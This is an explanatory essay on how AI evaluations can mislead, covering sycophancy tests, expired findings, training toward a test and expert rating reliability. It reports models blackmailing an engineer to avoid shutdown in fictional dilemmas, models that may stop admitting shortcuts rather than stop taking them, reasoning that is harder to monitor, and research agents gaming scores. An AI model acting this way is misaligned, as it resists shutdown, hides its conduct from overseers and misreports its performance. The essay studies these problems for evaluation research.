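This is clear evidence that a test's wording can decide its result, but weaker evidence about sycophancy. As Parikh points out, "maybe?" also softens the claim, so a model has less reason to object. Both options are reasonable, so agreeing isn't a mistake. A model that says no because the user wrote "right?" is still basing its answer on the user's phrasing, so −28 isn't obviously better than +28. The ideal score is zero, and a test that measures only excessive agreement would reward a model for going below zero.

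The software around a model can also affect the result. Parikh also tested coding agents by having the user insist on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies when it ran in Google's Gemini CLI, and in all six when it ran in another program, OpenCode. Six replies are very few, but if the difference is real, a team that rebuilds an incident in different software may fail to reproduce it and wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

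### What a vanished effect proves

Many published findings about AI models began much as incident-derived tests do. Somebody noticed an odd behavior, wrote prompts that brought it out, and reported how often it occurred. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings of this sort, using the original set-ups on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

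For each finding, they fitted a trend to the results and estimated how much of the original effect was left by September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired (including letter counting), 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

A tendency may persist even after newer models stop showing the behavior that revealed it. Fabricated citations may be an example. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT had fabricated 55% of the citations in its short literature reviews. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both rarely made any up. But two related problems, inventing names of software packages and making false claims about niche subjects, had only weakened. If all three come from one tendency to fill gaps with plausible inventions, good scores on a test for fabricated citations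 would now suggest that the problem was solved, even though programmers were still running into it.

Models may also have learned the particular prompts. Parikh warns that public test questions can enter training data, and the strawberry question is among the most public. Training on cases that resemble a test can also raise a model's score. But publication alone doesn't make an effect disappear, because the findings that persisted were public too.

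Some effects may have been weak from the start. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) retested published claims about how prompting techniques change a model's performance and found no statistically significant difference for nearly all of them. Queen and Zou checked whether they could reproduce the original results, which should reduce this problem.

An effect near zero may also be reversing. One expired finding was that models prefer abstracts written by AI, and its fitted trend had reversed instead of just fading. Parikh's "right?" effect also crossed zero. Anyone who measured it at that point would have reported no effect, but it soon reappeared with the opposite sign.

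The sycophancy results are the most relevant to the invented tester. Models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them, at least with the original prompts, but their tendency to praise whatever the user prefers has grown. Researchers have studied the first problem far more than the second, so perhaps developers fixed what they could measure. Queen and Zou's grouping of the results supports another explanation. They class giving up a correct answer mostly with failures of ability, and a more capable model may keep its answer because it can solve the problem more reliably. Greater ability would not reduce flattery in the same way.

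Even the improvement on facts may depend on how the user challenges the model. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. The seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, and some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. For the models with the lowest rates, the problem has practically vanished under repetition too, but a model with a high rate could pass a test with only one challenge and still mislead a user who persists.

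A blog post on the study, Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, concludes that researchers should publish faster. For a company with a library of old tests, the more pressing problem is that models keep scoring well on expired ones. If 22 of its 50 tests cover failures that no current model makes, every new model gets 44% of the marks from those tests alone.

### The case for incident-derived tests

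However, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that improving a model on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behavior in actual use. If such tests caught only the wording of old failures, one would expect little or no improvement outside them.

OpenAI gave no figures for this finding, so readers can't tell how much safer the behavior became or whether the improvement extended to forms of failure that the tests didn't include. If most failures in real use resemble past incidents, fixing only those forms would make the model noticeably safer even if the tendency behind them remained as strong as before. The statement is therefore good evidence that incident-derived tests are useful, but much weaker evidence that they address the underlying tendency.

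Sheahan and Carroll found another sign that tests that look very different can measure something in common. They used a language model to check replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, most of them from short, everyday chats, for any misaligned behavior. They compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. Eleven models had scores on both tests, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models ranked in the same order on each.

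If one broad quality makes a model behave well both in everyday chats and under deliberate provocation, a developer could learn something from a test of almost any form about how the model would do on the others. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as making things up. They had to infer some of the model names from release dates. A ranking across several companies and generations is also easier to predict than the change from one version to the next, which a launch decision depends on. SycoLens found almost no agreement between two kinds of pushback that look much more alike than WildChat and Petri do.

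Targeted tests may be the only good option for rare and serious failures. OpenAI doesn't expect replayed conversations to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A team that has seen such a failure once can write 50 variations on it within a day, but might wait months for another to appear in a random sample.

Targeted tests can also detect a change with far fewer prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 of every 100,000 ordinary replies and in 20% of its replies to 200 prompts taken from past incidents, and a fix halves both rates. Failures would fall from about 30 to about 15 in 100,000 ordinary replies, and from about 40 to about 20 on the 200 prompts. Chance typically moves either difference by about 7, so the 200 prompts give the clearer signal. But this example assumes that the fix halves both rates, which is what the two sides disagree about.

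### What would settle it

An experiment could test that assumption directly. After an incident, one group would write a test from the transcripts. A second group, which had never seen the transcripts, would get only a definition of the suspected tendency and write its own test using other topics and formats. The researchers would keep only the second group's items that the faulty model failed about as often as the first group's. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty could explain the result, as it might with Challenging Prompts. The researchers would also set aside a sample of ordinary conversations to replay.

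The developer would then correct the model using only the first group's test. Suppose the failure rate on that test falls from 40% to 10%. If the test captured the underlying tendency, the failure rates on the second test and in replayed conversations should fall by a similar proportion. If it captured only the surface form, the rate on the second test should stay near 40%, and the rate in ordinary use should fall only as far as users repeat the incident.

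The researchers would need a comparison model that received the same general updates without the correction. Queen and Zou found that many faults fade as models improve, so a developer could easily credit a targeted fix for a change that would have happened anyway. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment for many incidents, because one incident is a poor sample. The answer may well differ between tendencies. When researchers trained a model not to reassure users too readily, it also became less evasive, but it kept accepting users' doubtful premises.

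The second test doesn't have to cost much if a program can score it. Parikh's chat-based tests each cost a median of three cents per model, so a team could try a hundred wordings of an incident for a few dollars. Testing complaints about tone would cost more because people would have to read the replies.

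## What a better score shows after a model is trained toward the test

Suppose the developer in the invented example retrains the chatbot, and its score on the ten items rises from six to ten. Before retraining, the ten replies were a small sample of how the model behaved, because nobody had trained it to do well on those items. Retraining strengthens whatever behavior raises the score, and usually more than one kind of behavior can raise it. This is how Goodhart's law applies to training.

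The model may have become more candid in general, so that it also tells a proud author when a chapter drags. It may have become more candid only about the kinds of plans and beliefs in its training. Or it may have learned only the visible signs of candor, adding one critical sentence to every reply while still urging the user on, as in "You'll want a lease at some point, but don't let that slow you down!" This reply passes because the scoring rule gives a point for mentioning the lease.

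A held-out test on new topics would separate a general improvement from a narrow one. If it used the same scoring rule, it would not detect a change in the signs of the problem, since the model would add its critical sentence there too. To detect that change, the developer needs another held-out test that measures something else. For example, people could read each whole reply and judge what the user would probably do next. The table gives invented failure rates for a model that failed 40% of the items on each of the three tests before retraining.

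| What the training changed | Original test | New topics, same scoring rule | New topics, whole reply judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole tendency | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Only the tested form | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Only the visible signs | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Real results would usually fall between these rows. A model could also learn to add the critical sentence only on the tested topics. Its results would then look like the middle row until somebody reread its replies to the original items.

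The original test gives the same result in every row, so the developer can't use it to tell which change took place. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the training reached the whole tendency or only the tested form. If the model would pass the original test 95% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, a pass raises the probability of the first case from 50% to only 51%. If the model would pass a held-out test 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, a pass on that test would raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

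### Anthropic's training against blackmail

Anthropic made a similar comparison for a much more serious fault. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. Their test averaged three scenarios that give the model a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time.

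The researchers first trained the model on cases much like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted. Training on these transcripts reduced the failure rate only to 15%.

They then changed how the AI resisted by giving the model extra instructions while it generated the replies, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The replies now tended to explain why the tempting action would be wrong, and training on them worked much better.

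Finally, they tried material that looked quite unlike the test. It consisted of ordinary chats in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the model gives a thoughtful answer. In the test, the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act through software tools. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

| Training material | Tokens | Failures on the test |
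|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI resists and explains | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Anyone looking only at this test would rate the last two sets equally, apart from the resources they required. They differed on a held-out automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure, while training on dilemmas similar to the test's did not reduce misbehavior there. Kutasov and colleagues call attempts to train on cases like the test risky because "they reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". A developer would have a model about as likely to misbehave as before, and could no longer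 rely on the test to reveal it.

Anthropic also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on similar dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison adds only a little support for the experiment's result.

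The paper's title credits the reasons. They clearly helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the larger set of similar dilemmas also included reasons and the advice still did better on the audit. Using unfamiliar material wasn't enough either. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the failure rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Most likely, the model needed careful explanations and needed to see them applied outside the test.

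Other material that was far from the test also helped. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training also improved test results, even though the model never needed the tools. In the research-sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which shows how superficial a learned restraint can be.

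Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a single trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. In that case, correcting the behavior in the test corrects the whole fault. But they see blackmail as a symptom of something broader. A developer has to judge whether a fault is narrow or broad before choosing the training, and a transcript of one incident is little help in deciding.

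Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier success, because the researchers who worked on blackmail tried many sets of training material before they found one that generalized so well. A team without a held-out test could easily have stopped at one that didn't.

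### When only the signs improve

Suppose a developer tries to stop a model from taking shortcuts by penalizing it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it may take just as many and stop mentioning them.

A developer who counts only admitted shortcuts would see an improvement whether the model took fewer shortcuts or just admitted fewer. New prompts would not reveal which had happened if the grader still relied on the model's own account of its conduct. The developer would have to check the work itself, for instance by looking for skipped calculations.

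Such checks may become more important as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one reason Anthropic's team now works on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Those methods could also serve as a held-out check, as long as developers don't train the model to look good on them.

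### OpenAI's sycophancy scores after April 2025

In August 2025, four months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took conversations representative of real use and scored the model's replies for sycophancy. It then used that score as a reward signal in training, so the model was trained to score better.

OpenAI measured sycophancy after the training in two ways. The offline evaluation used realistic messages that could draw out a sycophantic reply. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also checked a random sample of replies to real users in early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5's main chat model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

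The chat model's offline sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, and the drop among real users was at least as large, so the improvement probably wasn't confined to the fixed messages used offline. But OpenAI's account of these tests doesn't define sycophancy or give a scoring rule. If the company applied the same rule in training and in both measurements, its figures would fit either a model that had become less sycophantic in general or one that had lost only the signs that the rule counts.

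Ye and colleagues, who use a different definition of sycophancy, report that GPT-5 "remains substantially sycophantic" on ELEPHANT's requests for advice. This is good evidence that OpenAI's training did not remove all sycophancy. It doesn't show that the training reduced only one form, because GPT-5 could have improved a great deal and still reassured users far more than people do. To settle that, somebody would have to run the April and August versions of ChatGPT's model on the same ELEPHANT prompts and compare the change with the 64%.

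OpenAI said it could not yet score some related problems well, including emotional dependency on the chatbot, partly because they seemed to be rare. Within months it had new test sets, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced undesirable replies by 65% to 80%. Even with a test for it, replies that encouraged emotional reliance became much more common with GPT-5.4.

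### A test that developers were not training toward

If developers' work against sycophancy had reduced the whole tendency, we would expect newer models to do better on tests that developers hadn't targeted. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports something close to such a test. The researchers sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including models in use in September 2026. Each message described one of 30 decisions from economics research, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and mentioned which way the user was leaning. Another language model then counted the arguments in each reply for and against that leaning.

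All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but since 2024 there has been no clear trend. The estimated change was a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, which could easily be chance. Ratings of how much the models agreed with and flattered users showed no significant trend either.

The flat trend across 17 companies counts against the fear that companies are making their models more sycophantic, but it is disappointing for efforts to fix the problem. The method could hide a modest fall in sycophancy. In 26.9% of cases the rater found no arguments on either side, and the researchers counted these as evenly balanced, which makes models look more alike. They also had to use a newer rater for models added after April 2026. The overall trend could also hide an improvement at one company.

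A one-sided reply isn't necessarily harmful. In the main part of the study, about 1,500 Americans each made ten of the decisions, some after chatting with an AI model and some without. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's leanings than against them. Yet the chats brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because people also picked up useful information. Most of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the one-sided arguments to push these people further apart. On questions with a correct answer, the chats made people somewhat more accurate.

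When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic by telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning, most of the convergence disappeared, although people still ended up no further apart than those who had no chat. Participants also found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, so users may not want unlimited flattery, even if they prefer approval to disapproval.

The study also found that, of three signs of sycophancy, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how a chat affected people's choices, followed by agreement and then flattery. A developer who trained a model to stop flattering people could therefore get a much better score while leaving the more influential behavior in place. But the chats lasted about three minutes and mostly concerned small sums or imaginary situations. Flattery may do more harm to someone in a family quarrel or a mental health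 crisis.

### Why it is still worth training on known failures

A developer who knows that a model encourages people to stop their medication should train it not to, even if the training fixes nothing else, because this protects users from real harm. The objection to direct training applies mainly to what the developer concludes from the better score.

There is also evidence that such training can generalize further when it targets several different tests at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to fix ten faults, including sycophancy and deception, in small open models. For each fault, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five sets of test items with different sources or framings. The researchers hid another set from the agents.

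On each set, the researchers measured how far a method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the figures instead of adding them. If a method closed 60% of the gap on one of two sets and none on the other, the ordinary average would be 30%, but the geometric mean would be zero. So an agent gained nothing by fixing one form and ignoring the rest.

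For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the secret set. The methods the researchers selected for further testing did better in almost all audits with Petri, which generates new scenarios designed to provoke misbehavior. When the agents targeted only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

The result for sycophancy is encouraging because the secret test took a quite different form from the training targets. The targets included opinions on users' work and ELEPHANT's Reddit conflicts, while in the secret test a user pressed a false premise over several turns. But an untrained model is easy to beat, and in comparison runs on sycophancy the agents' full set-up closed less than a third of the gap. When the researchers required more original methods, one for sycophancy scored at least as well on the training targets but did worse in the Petri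 audit.

The improvements also came with a decline in instruction following that the main scores didn't include. The decline occurred in all ten cases and was 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These models still passed the check on their general abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

When many methods are tried, a better score may also reflect luck and no real change in the model. Chen and colleagues chose each winner from roughly 150 scored methods. If chance typically moves a score by two points, the luckiest of 150 equally good methods will appear about five points better than it is. Some agents exploited this by running the same model again in the hope of a higher score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 methods that the researchers flagged for cheating. A held-out test guards against this error too, since luck on one test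 doesn't carry over to another.

A test provides independent evidence only while it stays out of the training. Chen and colleagues used the secret sets to choose which methods to examine further, so they relied on Petri for the final check. In a later experiment, they let an agent train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to do well on Petri itself. The trained model reached 65%, close to the released model's 72%, but Petri was no longer an independent check on that result. Similarly, ELEPHANT provided outside evidence about GPT-5, but a team that now trains on its Reddit conflicts needs another way to find out whether its model takes the user's side less often.

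New and rare faults often have no benchmark to train on, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, let alone a second one to hold out for checking the result. If the complaint is that a model agrees too warmly, a developer could train the model on the ten items and keep the tester's verdicts as the held-out check, provided that nobody trains the model on those too.

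## How reliable an expert's sense that something is off is

Keeping a tester's verdict as a held-out check makes sense only if the verdict is reliable enough to be useful. No AI company seems to have published a record of how often its testers' unease proved justified. OpenAI's testers became known because their unease about GPT-4o turned out to be right, and a team that felt just as uneasy about a harmless update would not have made the news. Better evidence comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers have compared experts' impressions with what happened later, and from a few recent studies in which experts rated AI models' replies.

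### Unlisted faults and combinations

An expert who judges a case as a whole can notice a fault that nobody has thought to list. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers went through specific cases with them and found a range of cues, including several that no medical or nursing publication had described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a checklist taken from adult medicine would have been misleading about those cues.

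The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital, then wrote a training program that taught new nurses what to look for. The nurses' intuition became a list, but nobody could have written it without them.

People can also react to a combination of features that are harmless separately. Praise for a sound plan is pleasant, and a friendly reply about a bad plan can still be honest, but praise for a bad plan is sycophantic. If a scoring rule adds a fixed number of points for praise to the points for everything else, praise counts the same whether the plan is good or bad, whatever number the developer chooses. Someone who reads both the plan and the reply can tell the difference. A developer can fix the rule by scoring whether praise is in proportion to merit, as Anthropic did in its study of guidance conversations, but only after someone has noticed the combination.

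### Doctors' gut feeling about sick children

Doctors who see sick children are in a similar position to OpenAI's testers. Serious infections are rare, the formal examination is often reassuring, and a doctor sometimes feels that something is wrong without knowing why. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) measured how reliable that feeling is.

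In a study of 3,890 children in Flanders, doctors recorded two opinions at the end of each consultation, before any test results came back. The first was their clinical impression, meaning whether the illness seemed serious given the child's history and examination. The second was any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. Later, 21 of the children went into hospital with a serious infection.

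The most useful results concern the 3,369 children whose illness the doctors had judged not serious. Six of them had a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about 46 of the children, including two of those six. The chance of a serious infection was therefore about 1 in 560 for the whole group and 1 in 23 for the children who had prompted a gut feeling.

That is a large increase among children whose clinical assessment had found nothing alarming. But 44 of the 46 alarms were false, and the doctors had no gut feeling about four of the six children they had misjudged. The feeling was 25.5 times as common among the seriously ill children as among the others, but with so few serious cases the margin of error is very wide, from 7.9 to 82. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that a doctor who has such a feeling examine the child fully, ask a more experienced colleague and tell the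 parents what to watch for. They don't recommend sending every such child to hospital.

Parents strongly influenced what the doctors felt. When parents said the illness was different from any the child had had before, the odds of a gut feeling were about 36 times as high. Drowsiness, not laughing, abnormal breathing, weight loss and convulsions also contributed, but a high temperature did not. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite other research suggesting that gut feeling depends above all on knowing what is normal, and much less on knowing the dangerous illness. This is encouraging for people who test AI models, because someone who has used the previous version every day for months knows well how it normally behaves, even without any theory of sycophancy. It is also a reason to take users seriously when they say a tool has changed, as Claude Code users did.

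Senior doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than those of junior doctors. Senior doctors also less often reported a gut feeling separate from their ordinary assessment, perhaps because that assessment had come to include the signs that trigger the feeling.

Later research has been less favorable. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, 518 clinicians in England assessed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, a gut feeling did not predict whether a child would come back with a worse illness. This is hard to interpret because the feeling came partly from signs such as pallor, wheezing and low energy. If the researchers adjusted for those signs, the feeling added little to a thorough list of signs but might still have helped a doctor without one. Clinicians with a gut feeling also prescribed more antibiotics and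 referred more children to hospital, which may have prevented some of the illnesses they feared.

In *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling*, a study of children with fever, doctors more often had a gut feeling that something was wrong when the child turned out to have a serious bacterial infection. But this feeling was of limited use for predicting infection, especially when the doctor was still in training. A sense that the child had a mild illness that would pass was more useful, and did predict the absence of a serious infection.

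The Flemish result is therefore probably close to the best case. In all three studies, a hospital record or a later visit also showed who had been right, and testers of AI models usually have nothing comparable.

### Why formulas often beat experts

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The experts, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted outcomes such as success in school or whether an offender would commit another crime. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the experts had. According to Kahneman and Klein, a review by Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 and experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

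Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even a crude formula can predict better than experts. Psychology professors at the University of Oregon rated how well 111 graduate students were doing. The admissions committee's ratings from when it chose the students had a correlation of only 0.19 with the professors' ratings. A formula fitted to the students' test scores, college grades and the selectivity of their colleges reached 0.38, and giving the three numbers equal weight reached 0.48. The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year, but the pattern is typical of this research.

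Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. In one study, 29 clinical psychologists judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A researcher built a formula for each psychologist that reproduced how they weighed the profile, and 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. The formulas were derived entirely from the psychologists' judgments, and did better because they treated the same profile the same way every time.

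Dawes drew a distinction that matters for AI testers. He argued that people, especially experts, "are much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". In his best example, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

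So the formula depended on the doctors knowing which features to look for and being able to recognize them. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, makes the same point about another of Dawes's formulas, which predicts a couple's happiness from how often they make love minus how often they fight. The weights are arbitrary, but someone sensible chose the variables. A formula based on rainfall in Nigeria would be just as simple but wouldn't predict the couple's happiness.

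In the invented case, the tester who complained of warmth had found a variable missing from the colleague's ten items. In Dawes's view, that is the most valuable thing the tester could contribute. If the company then wanted to rank five versions, it would probably do better to have the same tester mark each reply for praise, pushback and frankness and add up the marks than to ask the tester for a ranking from memory.

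However, Dawes's claim covers only comparisons in which the expert and the formula work from the same codable information. A fault that nobody has listed isn't in the formula at all. Kahneman and Klein also name several conditions for building a good formula:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- a reliable, measurable outcome
- many similar cases
- benefits that justify the cost
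- little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete

A sycophancy test for a new model will usually lack several of these conditions. Developers can't be confident that they have listed the right behaviors, they rarely learn how the model's advice affected users, and the next version may fail in a new way. The evidence for formulas comes from settings where people already knew what they were trying to predict and could check it.

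An expert's feeling can also be one input to a formula that fixes how much the feeling counts. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a four-item rule for excluding serious infections in children: the clinician's gut feeling, shortness of breath, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhea in a child aged 1 to 2.5 years. Of children with a serious infection, 97% have at least one of these, and 87% of other children have none.

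### How much experts agree with one another

If experts' impressions were mostly accurate, the experts would mostly agree. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, researchers rated how sycophantic various behaviors were, and a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.184. So about 18% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the behaviors, and the rest came from differences between experts and from chance.

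Averaging several experts' ratings helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If one expert's rating has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* experts has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Five experts would reach about 0.53, ten about 0.69, and all 106 about 0.96, the figure Ye and colleagues report. A company that wanted 0.80 would need 18 experts. The margin of error for a single expert's reliability runs from 0.117 to 0.312, so a panel of five could fall anywhere between 0.40 and 0.69. The experts also rated one-line descriptions of behavior rather than actual models, so testers who talk to the same model for an afternoon might agree more or less than these experts did.

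Experts' reliability seems to depend heavily on the question they are asked. Four members of the same team rated the same 24 descriptions on narrower scales, such as whether a behavior was explicit or implicit. Their reliability was between 0.47 and 0.86, but they had helped write both the descriptions and the scales, which gave them a great advantage over the surveyed experts. Still, the result suggests that people can see much the same thing in a behavior and disagree about whether to call it sycophancy.

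Overall ratings can be reliable. In simulated clinical exams, an examiner can either tick off a list of actions or rate the whole performance on a few broad scales. The pooled reliability between examiners is similar for the two methods, about 0.78 for broad ratings and 0.81 for checklists. Broad ratings are more consistent from one task to the next (0.80, compared with 0.69), and examiners can use the same scale for many tasks, while each task needs its own checklist.

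Checklists and trained examiners are both better than their reputation. Many medical teachers used to believe that checklists fail to reward expertise, because an experienced doctor may reach the right answer without taking every listed step. That belief rested mainly on two psychiatry exercises, and when residents in their first to fourth years of training went through 27 internal medicine exercises, only one exercise clearly supported it. The trained examiners, however, knew in advance what a good performance looked like, and they judged tasks they had probably seen many times.

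Experts who rate AI replies have done much worse. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. After spending 90 minutes practicing with the rating scales and discussing their differences, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

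A single psychiatrist's reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality being rated, and was 0.27 overall. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it only to 0.53. They disagreed most about replies involving hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage. But these figures overstate the disagreement, since scores differed from the panel's mean by only about half a point on average. Reliability is low whenever the things being rated are much alike, as replies from four well-known models may have been.

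Some of the disagreement was systematic. One of the eight qualities was whether a reply was clear about the limits of an AI model. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this quality. When Expert A gave a reply a 4, Expert C nearly always gave it a 2. In interviews, Expert C explained that the model had to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional to get a high grade. Expert A was satisfied if the model didn't claim to be a therapist and suggested seeing one.

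Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that no expert holds, and that better measurement can't resolve a disagreement about values. They are right about the average, but better questions could at least show where the disagreement lies. A and C would almost certainly have agreed on whether a reply contained the words "I'm an AI". The company could then decide openly whether to require that reminder, instead of letting the decision depend on how many psychiatrists like C it had hired.

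The study also raises a problem for Dawes's advice. The psychiatrists had eight separate scales, but their ratings of how severe a harm would be and how likely it was were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.91. Jafari and colleagues think the raters relied on a single overall sense of risk. Experts given separate scales may not make separate judgments, so a developer who adds up their ratings may be counting one impression several times.

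Agreement was similarly low among counseling experts in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), which had them rate simulated Japanese-language sessions between an AI counselor and an AI client. A single expert's reliability was 0.20 to 0.26 on most scales. Eight to ten experts rated each session, and the averaging formula gives a reliability of about 0.67 to 0.78 for their average rating. Reliability was only 0.03 on a scale for how the counselor dealt with a client's reluctance to change, because the simulated clients were compliant and showed little reluctance.

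Yet in their written comments, the experts complained that the AI counselor was too directive and reflected emotions only superficially. Language models that scored the same sessions often missed these problems, rewarding a respectful tone, a coherent structure and quick planning despite the lack of emotional depth. An expert whose score is of little use may still write a comment worth following up, much as the doctors in Dawes's example could see the right features in a biopsy but not combine them.

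A better scoring rule can raise agreement considerably. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a test of chatbot safety in mental health whose developers cut the number of questions and made each answer determine the next question. After training, practicing clinicians reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. Language models that applied the same rule agreed with the clinicians at least as well.

This is strong evidence that experts can agree about such replies. But the developers reached that agreement partly by dropping questions. If those were the questions clinicians disagreed about, the higher agreement came with some loss of coverage. A panel that rates only whether a chatbot gave a suicidal user a crisis number will agree very well, but its ratings won't show whether the reply was cold.

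### What one person can notice in 40 conversations

A tester can only react to what happens in the conversations they have. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 82% of respondents had judged models informally by trying them out, most often on tasks from their own work or by comparing two models side by side. The researchers used the same method to choose the language models that helped with their own analysis. Most people who test this way will see only a few dozen conversations, and these will resemble one another.

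Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 50 conversations and a tester reads a random sample of 40. The chance that the fault appears at least once is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The table gives the same calculation for larger random samples and for other faults.

| How often the fault occurs | 40 conversations | 200 conversations | 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
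| 1 in 50 | 55% | 98% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 18% | 63% |

If a fault appears in 1 in 50 conversations, five testers who read 40 conversations each will almost certainly encounter it between them, but they might not recognize it. A tester who always notices the fault has a 55% chance of catching it in 40 conversations. If the tester notices it only half the time it appears, that chance falls to 33%.

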